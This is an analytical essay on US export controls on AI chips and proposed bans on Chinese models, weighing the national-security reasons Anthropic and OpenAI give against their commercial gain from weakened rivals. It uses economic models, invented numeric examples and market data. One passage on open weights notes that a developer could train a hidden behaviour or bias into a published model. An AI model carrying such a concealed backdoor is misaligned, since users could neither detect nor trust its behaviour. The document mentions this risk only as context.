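# AI developers' support for export controls and bans on Chinese models: national security and competitive interest

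## Background: the companies, the chips and the models in dispute

Since January 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the American companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, have asked the US government for measures that mainly affect their Chinese competitors. Between them, they have sought tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, bans on Chinese models, and penalties for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Both companies give national security as the reason. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) warns that the Chinese government could use advanced AI to automate repression, strengthen its army and break into foreign computer systems.

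The same measures would also leave the two companies with fewer or weaker rivals, so the requests may address a danger, protect a business, or do both. A company can profit from a justified measure or sincerely support an ineffective one, so its motives and the measure's merits need separate examination. The conclusions may also differ for chips and models.

### What a frontier developer sells

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. The developer repeatedly feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly. In a later stage, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems,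 and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded.

Customers pay to use the trained model, either by subscribing to a chat assistant or by connecting their own software to the model and paying by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) described customers ranging from Fortune 500 companies and government agencies to small businesses and consumers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets customers download its best models. But a customer who finds a cheaper model of similar quality can often switch with little work, so a good Chinese model is a commercial problem for both companies, apart from any other concerns it raises.

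Developing AI models takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, uses invented round numbers to explain why developers want more of it: a $1 million training run might yield a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million run 40%, and a $100 million run 60%. If a better technique doubles what a developer gets from each chip, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million, but developers have tended to spend the saving on a larger model.

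The final training run is only part of what an AI developer spends. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model cost about $6 million. Amodei repeats press reports, without vouching for them, that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, which it could use for experiments and for models not yet ready for release.

Running a finished model also takes chips, which must pass the text through the model's weights again for each word fragment in an answer. A developer with many customers does this constantly, so a chip shortage limits how many people it can serve as well as how good its next model will be. Anthropic has an interest in stressing this because it supports the case for the export controls the company wants, but few people in the industry doubt the link between compute and capability. They disagree about whether withholding chips slows Chinese developers enough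 to matter.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips in question but has no factories to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them and depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Computing capacity is usually counted in Nvidia H100s. An H100 cost somewhat over $23,000 in early 2025, based on Anthropic's figure of about $40 million for 1,700.

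This narrow supply chain keeps chips scarce. It also makes them unusually easy to control, because every link is in the United States or a friendly country. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, but Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic says China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to export a listed chip applies for a licence, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case"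 review leaves the outcome open. The Act lets BIS change these policies without prior notice or public comment, as it did in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A company can therefore get a control tightened or lifted by persuading a few officials, without a vote in Congress.

BIS can target particular companies through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods or technology without a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the list's weakness is that it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. After BIS listed Huawei, the company sold its Honor business to a consortium with ties to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American firms.

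A control on a technology can cover a whole country, but it must set a threshold between banned and permitted chips, and designers can make chips that fall just below it. BIS uses the "foreign direct product rule" to control goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment, so it can restrict what TSMC ships from Taiwan.

Since 2022 the US has repeatedly changed which chips can be sold to China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had a slower connection between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), and DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 BIS based the limits on total processing performance, a measure of raw speed, which brought those chips under the controls too. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was weaker than the H100 for initial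 training but very good at generating text. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and 140 names to the Entity List. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited the AI chips each could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That spring the Trump administration also required a licence for the H20, then approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for the stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, under a policy that the law firm Pillsbury describes as trading sales for a 25% fee to the government. In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again, this time on rented chips.

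One condition of the January 2026 change requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same scarce supply, so they may end up using chips that are not sold to China.

Chinese companies that could not import chips such as the H100 had been able to get round the controls by renting access to them in data centres elsewhere. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to ship controlled chips to any country if they know that the chips will go into a certain kind of data centre. The rule covers data centres that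 provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS calculates the units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American buyers there. The Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from those five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the administration stopped enforcing it.

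### Using a Chinese model: hosted service or downloaded weights

The dispute is about both chips and finished Chinese models. With the models, almost everything depends on how people use them.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives whatever the user types and can store it. A provider in China may have to hand that data to the authorities. Any provider can also change the model overnight or withdraw it.

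The developer of an open-weights model publishes its weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model. It runs on the user's own machines, which don't need an internet connection, and no data goes back to the developer unless other software sends it. The developer can't alter or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. The largest models need several expensive chips, so many people rent access from a third company that has downloaded the weights. An American bank can therefore use a Chinese model on an American cloud without its data reaching China.

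A worry about data is a good reason to restrict a model's hosted service but not its weights. OpenAI proposed a ban partly on privacy grounds, and Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear which of the two OpenAI meant.

Weights carry their own risks, though. Anthropic points out that anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, including those meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is true wherever the model runs, and equally true of open weights from an American company. A developer could also train a bias or hidden behaviour into a model before publishing it, and users cannot find it by reading the weights. Testing may reveal it, and a downloaded copy at least stays the same between tests, whereas a hosted model may change.

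Four Chinese developers recur in the argument:

- **DeepSeek**, a Hangzhou company, released its R1 model in January 2025; its app went to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.
- **Moonshot**, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, including the Kimi K3 that figures in the 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weights models.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models and, unlike a start-up, can sell them along with its own data centres.
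- **Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

All four have published weights, but this may not last. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

### What the American developers have asked for

The requests below, listed by date, introduced the main measures in dispute. Google and Anthropic made opposing requests. Both are frontier developers, but Google also sells cloud computing around the world.

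- **29 January 2025:** Amodei argues for well-enforced chip controls on China and says that the US should ban sales of the H20.
- **6 March 2025:** Anthropic asks the White House to control the H20, reduce the 1,700 H100s that a buyer in a middle-tier country could order without a licence, require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries, and give BIS more money for enforcement.
- **13 March 2025:** OpenAI proposes that the diffusion rule's most favoured countries ban Chinese-made AI equipment, and Chinese models that create privacy and security risks, in wording that appears in TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*.
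- **March 2025:** Google asks that export rules, the diffusion rule above all, avoid "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, according to Just Security.
- **April 2025:** In Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, the company asks the government to strengthen the diffusion rule, with a lower licence-free threshold but more chips for middle-tier countries that have secure data centres and sign agreements.
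- **July 2025:** In Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company welcomes much of the administration's AI strategy and calls for strict export controls as a next step.
- **14 May 2026:** Anthropic asks for action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centres, suggests a law to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and urges the government to promote American AI abroad; BIS acted on the data centres six months later.

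## How a restriction on foreign competitors can profit the company that proposes it

Most of the requests listed above would make a Chinese developer's work slower or more expensive, or remove its product from the American market. Two short economics papers from 1983 supply most of the theory of how a company can profit from rules like these, one on where the profit comes from and one on why governments so often adopt such rules.

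### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) starts from a puzzle in antitrust law, which forbids companies to exclude competitors unreasonably. In the textbook method of exclusion, predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its competitor gives up, then raises prices. But a large company loses money faster than its smaller victim and can only hope to recover it later.

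A company that raises its competitors' production costs avoids both problems. A competitor with higher costs soon cuts its output, so the company can immediately raise its own price or gain market share, even if the competitor never leaves the market. The company may not have to spend much, either. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it. Their other examples include persuading suppliers to refuse a rival, bidding for a scarce input, and lobbying for regulations that rivals find harder to meet. A chip export control combines elements of all three, since it is a government rule that stops the best suppliers of a scarce input from serving the rival.

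Their model has one large firm, which sets the price, and a "fringe" of small competitors, which accept that price and sell as much as they profitably can. The large firm serves whatever demand is left. Suppose a measure adds an amount ΔMC to the fringe's marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. The fringe then supplies less, and buyers turn to the large firm. If the large firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by roughly

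Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where s is the number of extra units the fringe would supply for each dollar on the price, and d is the number of units that buyers would stop buying. The measure pays if Δp is greater than the increase in the large firm's own average cost. With s at 30, d at 10 and ΔMC at $2, the price rises by $1.50, so the large firm gains as long as the measure adds less than $1.50 to its own cost per unit. If buyers would rather go without than pay more, d is very large and the gain almost disappears.

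Salop and Scheffman's model fits the AI market only loosely. Its large firm is also the cheapest producer, whereas Chinese developers charge less than American ones. But the reasoning still holds, because it depends on how many buyers turn to the large firm when a competitor's supply shrinks.

Salop and Scheffman also concluded that a measure which raises costs and prices without raising demand leaves buyers and sellers, taken together, worse off. Their analysis excludes benefits to anyone outside the market, such as a hospital that a restriction might protect from a cyberattack, so we can't use it to judge whether a security measure is worthwhile.

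Most of the early theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, extended it to fixed costs, which a company pays no matter how much it sells. Chip controls affect both kinds. More expensive chips for running a model increase the cost of every answer, which soon raises prices. More expensive chips for training don't change the price of existing models, but they may lead a developer to postpone or cancel its next one.

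### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that ask a government to raise a rival's costs rarely give that as the reason. *Bootleggers and Baptists* draws on Yandle's experience as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find industry on his side. But many regulators knew their economics, and some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

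Yandle explained this with a parable about laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby vigorously for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the bars are their competition. Yandle thought such arrangements worked best when there was a serious public concern, because a rule that addresses the concern can also move money from one group to another.

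In Yandle's account, regulators want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs low and stay on good terms with legislators, so they favour simple, uniform rules. A ban on all Chinese models is much easier to administer than a test of what each model can do, and it also removes more competition.

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists are different people, but a single AI developer can have both motives. Its staff may sincerely fear what the Chinese government would do with a powerful model while its shareholders profit from keeping that model out of the market. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that developers that keep their weights private stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those that publish them. A developer's profit from a restriction doesn't show whether the restriction is good policy, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show whether Sunday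 closing was a good law.

### Four ways a restriction can pay

The simplest way a restriction can profit the company that proposes it is by removing a cheaper product from the market. Some of that product's customers will buy from the company instead, and the company no longer has to match the lower price. A ban on Chinese models could benefit other AI developers in this way, but their positions on a ban differ. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse.

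A restriction can also delay a rival's next model. Chip controls may leave a Chinese developer with less compute for training and experiments, and penalties for distillation may discourage it from saving time by training on another model's outputs. American developers then keep their lead longer, along with the customers who will pay for the best model available.

Chip controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. A complete ban on sales to China would leave more than the January 2026 condition that protects American orders. But every American company that buys chips would share the benefit, including the proposer's competitors. The benefit is also smaller for chips like the H20, which American developers would not choose for training. They would gain only if the factory capacity and memory used to make those chips went into better ones.

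Finally, a government can direct its own spending. The annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. In November 2026, two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A rule on contract work would also apply to the private companies that supply the government.

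### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, an American firm and a Chinese developer together sell 100 units a month, and their models do the job equally well. The government then bans the Chinese model. Half of its customers switch to the American firm, and the other half stop buying.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| American firm's sales | 60 units at $10 | 80 units at $10 |
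| American firm's cost | $4 a unit | $4 a unit |
| American firm's profit | $360 | $480 |
| Chinese developer's sales | 40 units at $2 | none |
| Bill for the 20 units that switch | $40 | $200 |

The American firm gains $120, a $6 margin on each of the 20 units that switch. The customers who switch pay $160 more, so Americans as a group are at least $40 worse off, before counting the loss to customers who stop buying. The ban is worth having only if the harm it prevents is greater than the total loss.

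The American firm's gain depends heavily on the share of customers who switch to it. If it won only a tenth of the 40 units, it would gain $24. People who chose a model because it cost $2 may not want one at $10, and those who do may buy from another American company. A developer that lobbies for a ban pays for its own lobbying but shares the new customers with its domestic competitors.

The gain could be larger if the ban also spares the firm a price cut. Suppose that without a ban the firm would have had to cut its price to $8 to keep its 60 customers. Its monthly profit would have been $240, so the ban is worth $240 a month instead of $120. A company can have a strong commercial interest in a restriction even if it has lost almost no customers so far.

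A restriction can also profit the American firm by delaying a competitor's release. Suppose the Chinese developer is about to release a better model that would take 10 units a month from the American firm. Each month of delay is worth $60 to the firm, and six months are worth $360, as much as it earned in a month before the ban. Further delay is worth nothing once the firm has a new model of its own that would have kept those customers anyway.

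American developers' lead over Chinese ones is short enough for a few months to matter. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, later put the gap for open-weights models at about four months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If the lead is four months, delaying Chinese developers by two months would extend it by half. Supporters of chip controls want that delay for security reasons, so a control that works better for security will usually also be worth more to American developers.

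If the Chinese model in the example is harmless, the ban costs Americans at least $40. If the model hides code that would do $500 of damage, the ban saves them up to $460. The American firm gains $120 in both cases because its profit doesn't depend on the danger, so we can't tell from the gain alone whether the firm is honest or cynical in asking for the ban.

A company that would profit from a ban may be right to request one, but its request is weaker evidence of danger than a request from an independent body. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an independent body would propose a ban in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, while a company that stands to profit would propose one in 90% and 60% of those cases, respectively. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real should be about 89% sure of it after hearing from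 the independent body, but only 60% sure after hearing from the company.

### How much business Chinese models take

How much a company would gain from a restriction depends on how many customers Chinese models take from American developers and how many of those customers would come back. Good figures for either are scarce.

In *Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weights models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. They attributed this to the models' cost, ease of customisation and near-leading performance, and found no American open-weights model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Part of the committees' evidence came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

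Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

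Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. A free download can replace a paid subscription, so Chinese developers' revenue is a poor guide to how much business American developers lose. But three companies are too few to show how common this is, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees called the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive." According to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, Airbnb had told CNBC that its AI ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was limited.

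The price gap is easier to measure. Developers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Forkast reports that a million tokens of input cost $0.14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For a million tokens of output, Sinolytics gives prices of $0.28 for V4 Flash and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both comparisons set a very cheap model against a flagship, and a customer with a simple task could choose a cheaper American model instead. The data team at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, told CNBC that Chinese open-weights models usually cost 60% to 90% less than the American flagships. The invented example above, with prices of $2 and $10, falls inside that range.

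OpenRouter also publishes the most widely quoted usage figures. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that business customers sent through it. Since early February 2026, their share had been at least 30% every week, with a peak of 46%, according to Forkast, citing a CNBC investigation published that July. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that in July Chinese models took the top five places for the first time, and that by August their share of all traffic was above 60%.

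These numbers show fast growth in a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handles only 1–2% of the world's tokens, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a written summary of a technology talk show. It attracts people who like to switch between models, while customers committed to OpenAI or Anthropic usually connect to those companies directly.

Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If they handled 60% of the tokens at prices 60% to 90% lower, they would receive between 13% and 38% of the money. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that the volume of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sevenfold between March and August 2026, while the company's earnings per token fell by about 60% as its roughly 5% fee applied to cheaper tokens. Some of the new traffic must also come from tasks that nobody would have run at American prices, so a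 ban would not move that traffic to American developers.

There are also signs of lost business outside OpenRouter. Lindy, an American company that sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. In August 2026 OpenAI was also cutting prices, by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic had abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributed these changes to Chinese competition. That is plausible, though OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Google, and models get cheaper to run as techniques improve.

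Amodei has described the threat as small. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports him saying in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model. The quotation is second-hand, and he had a reason to stress the American lead because he was arguing that chip controls helped preserve it. He was also speaking about contracts with large businesses, a few weeks before Chinese models' share on OpenRouter settled above 30%. A customer that kept its contract with Anthropic but sent half its work to a cheaper model would not count as a lost deal.

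Even so, the statement fits with other evidence that Chinese models compete mostly for cheaper and simpler work. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also expected the leading American developers to be fine. If this is right, a ban would bring Anthropic few new large contracts. Its commercial interest would be more in holding its prices and delaying a Chinese model that could one day win large contracts. OpenAI's 80% price cut suggests that cheaper models already face substantial pressure on prices.

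### Five tests for a proposal

Each of these measures could profit the companies that ask for it, so judging them requires other evidence, and five tests can help. The first concerns a measure's merit, the next three mainly concern the company's motive, and the fifth, outside support, bears on both.

1. Fit of remedy to danger: how far would the measure reduce the danger given as its reason, compared with narrower measures? Suppose that 10 of the 40 Chinese units in the example come from a hosted service that sends data to China, and the other 30 run from downloaded weights on American machines. If half the affected customers switch, banning the hosted service alone earns the American firm $30. Banning both earns it $120 and keeps no more data out of China, so the wider ban needs a further reason.

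2. Whether the proposer is bound too. A safety requirement that applies to every developer is more convincing than one that applies only to foreign ones, but the wording of a rule can mislead. A restriction on all open-weights models costs nothing to a company that publishes none. Salop and Scheffman mention a case in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for large firms and small ones alike, but hurt the small firms more because they relied more on labour. What matters is how much the rule costs the proposer compared with its rivals.

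3. What the proposer gives up. A company that turns away paying customers for the reason it gives the government has backed its words with money. The sacrifice has to be weighed against the gain, though. Giving up $50 to obtain a rule worth $120 is good business.

4. Consistency when interests change. A company may ask for a control while it would profit, and then hold to that position or abandon it once the control starts to cost it money. A change of position isn't always suspicious, because the danger may have changed as well. The telling case is one in which only the company's interests have moved.

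5. Support from parties with nothing to gain. Researchers, officials and former officials who sell neither chips nor models can supply the independent judgement that a developer can't, provided that they don't depend on a developer for money. Opponents need the same scrutiny. According to TechRepublic, nearly 200 American start-ups have argued that broad restrictions on Chinese models would raise their costs and strengthen the large vendors. They may well be right, but they are also the customers who would have to pay the extra $160.

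## What Anthropic asked for on chip exports and the AI diffusion rule

Anthropic's most detailed request to the US government concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office and the Trump administration abandoned four months later. The rule applied mostly to countries other than China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips directly, but they could still get them through a company in a third country or rent them in a data centre there. BIS therefore tried to limit how many advanced chips went outside the United States and its closest allies.

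### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified its limits on the grounds that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance.

The rule put every country in one of three tiers. Tier 1 was 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy as many chips as they liked. Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused chips. Tier 2 was everyone else. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that this put Switzerland, Israel and India in the same tier as Yemen, and left Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, out of Tier 1.

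Each Tier 2 country could import chips with up to 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), this cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards it. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Because BIS set the cap in units of performance, a country would reach it with fewer chips as chips improved. About 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s would match the performance of 50,000 H100s.

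There were several ways to get more:

- A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order just under 1,700 H100s without a licence. It only had to notify BIS, and the order did not count towards the country's cap.
- Companies could double their volume if their government signed an agreement with the US, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a law firm's summary.
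- A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards could build up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
- An American cloud company could build abroad under a single authorisation, provided that it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the US, three-quarters in the US and Tier 1 together, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those that took more than about 10²⁶ calculations to train. That threshold was about ten times the scale of GPT-4. Models with openly published weights were exempt, so this part of the rule applied to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and not to DeepSeek.

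The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. They never had to, because BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

### The argument for chip controls

Anthropic made its case in three documents: Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department that April, and the *2028* paper of May 2026. Put together, the argument has five claims:

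1. More compute makes more capable models.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself.
3. Very powerful AI will arrive soon.
4. The country that gets there first will gain decisive power.
5. A narrow lead pushes developers to cut safety work.

If the claims about compute, Chinese chips and timing are right, controls could hold China back when it matters most. The claims about power and safety are separate reasons to want that, so the case could still hold if one of them were wrong.

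DeepSeek's V3 looked like a counterexample to the claim about compute, because it was a good model that had apparently cost very little to train. Amodei guessed that better techniques were cutting the cost of any given level of performance about fourfold a year. The American models in the comparison were about a year old, so matching them should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he estimated was equivalent to using about half the compute. A model that cost an eighth as much as those American models would therefore have been on trend.

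This is a reasonable defence, but Chinese developers benefit from better techniques too, which limits how long a chip shortage can hold them back. Suppose American developers have 11 times as much compute as Chinese ones, the ratio that a study cited by Anthropic expects if the US tightens its controls. If techniques improve fourfold a year and China's stock of chips stays the same, Chinese developers reach today's American level after t years, where

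4ᵗ = 11, so t = log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

If Chinese developers' compute also triples every year, they improve twelvefold a year and need about 12 months to catch up. Anthropic says that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so its claim at least fits its own figures. The calculation is rough because the ratio of 11 compares whole national industries rather than single training runs, and because a Chinese developer that learns from American models' outputs would catch up sooner.

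Anthropic compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's by computing per watt. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much as Nvidia's GB200 and only 14% more than Huawei's 2019 chip, while Nvidia's efficiency had improved by 167% since 2020. Efficiency is a weak test here, because a country with plenty of cheap electricity can run inefficient chips, and Anthropic itself lists abundant energy among China's strengths. Quantity matters more. In 2025 Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's leading chips were made without defects, a share that had not risen in five years. In 2026 it cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027.

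Export controls might weaken this claim by giving China a reason to build up its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that China's main industrial programmes for chips began years before the controls and still haven't closed the gap. That timing shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they may still have added to it, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei.

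Anthropic thinks that risk is worth taking, and that acting on chips should come first, because it expects powerful AI soon. If powerful AI were twenty years away, China would have time to build its own supply chain, and the controls might do little except speed that up. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips. The April comment gave a similar date for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The *2028* paper forecasts such systems by 2028. As evidence of the pace, Anthropic pointed to its Claude Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in April 2026 than they had in all of 2025.

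Amodei hedged his claims about what a lead in AI would bring. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the US and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and that they might turn this into a lasting lead because AI can help build better AI. If both sides had powerful AI, he wrote, China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Three months later, in its comment to the Commerce Department, Anthropic wrote without hedging that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage." By 2026 Anthropic was more cautious again. It wrote that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, and that a country with slightly worse models could still win by putting them to use faster.

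The officials deciding on the rule received the strong version of the claim, which is also the hardest to support. But the case for controls does not depend on it. For instance, a lead of a year or two in finding software vulnerabilities would be valuable to whichever government had it, even if the other side eventually caught up.

Anthropic makes the claim about safety only in the *2028* paper, which argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of the previous year. That figure describes Chinese developers' practices and doesn't show that a narrow lead makes American developers test less. American developers also race each other, and chip controls on China don't change that. A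 longer lead would give them more time for safety work, but none of the paper's three policy areas would require them to use it that way.

### What the comment asked for

In April 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to keep the diffusion rule and strengthen it in three ways.

Anthropic asked for agreements with Tier 2 governments. A country with secure data centres could get more chips by agreeing to measures against smuggling. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it could host a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. That agreement would require the country to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and against Chinese use of its chips over the internet, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

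Anthropic also asked BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on orders that needed no licence. Anthropic explained in its public summary that smugglers could place many orders just below the limit. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,699 chips each would get 50,970 in total, more than the cap for a whole country, and none would count towards that cap. Anthropic wanted the government's licensing committee to set the new limit and did not propose a figure itself.

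Anthropic's remaining request was for more money and staff for BIS. It also supported restricting the export of some model weights and urged the government not to suspend the rule while revising it, arguing that Chinese companies would use the delay to stockpile chips. It cited reports that they had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted that chip.

These requests address the danger of smuggling fairly well. A lower limit closes a gap, and enforcement money makes any control work better without widening it. The agreements would have sent more chips abroad, to countries that could protect them, and a company that only wanted to keep the supply for itself would not ask for that.

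Anthropic's comment also asked that any changes to the rule ensure that AI data centre construction "takes place in America and by American firms." It warned that if there were no controls, foreign subsidies and cheap power would draw data centres overseas, as had happened with factories for solar panels and batteries. It also wrote that "the compute available to American labs is constrained by supply," and that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build both at home and abroad in the near term.

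If a cap stops a Malaysian data centre from buying 20,000 chips, someone else can buy them, most likely American developers such as Anthropic or the cloud companies that serve them. These buyers benefit whether or not the Malaysian chips would ever have reached China.

Security is a reason to want data centres on American soil, where the government can protect them and foreign governments can't seize them. The preference for American firms is harder to justify by the dangers described in the comment, because a Japanese company running a well-guarded data centre in Ohio would keep its chips away from China just as well.

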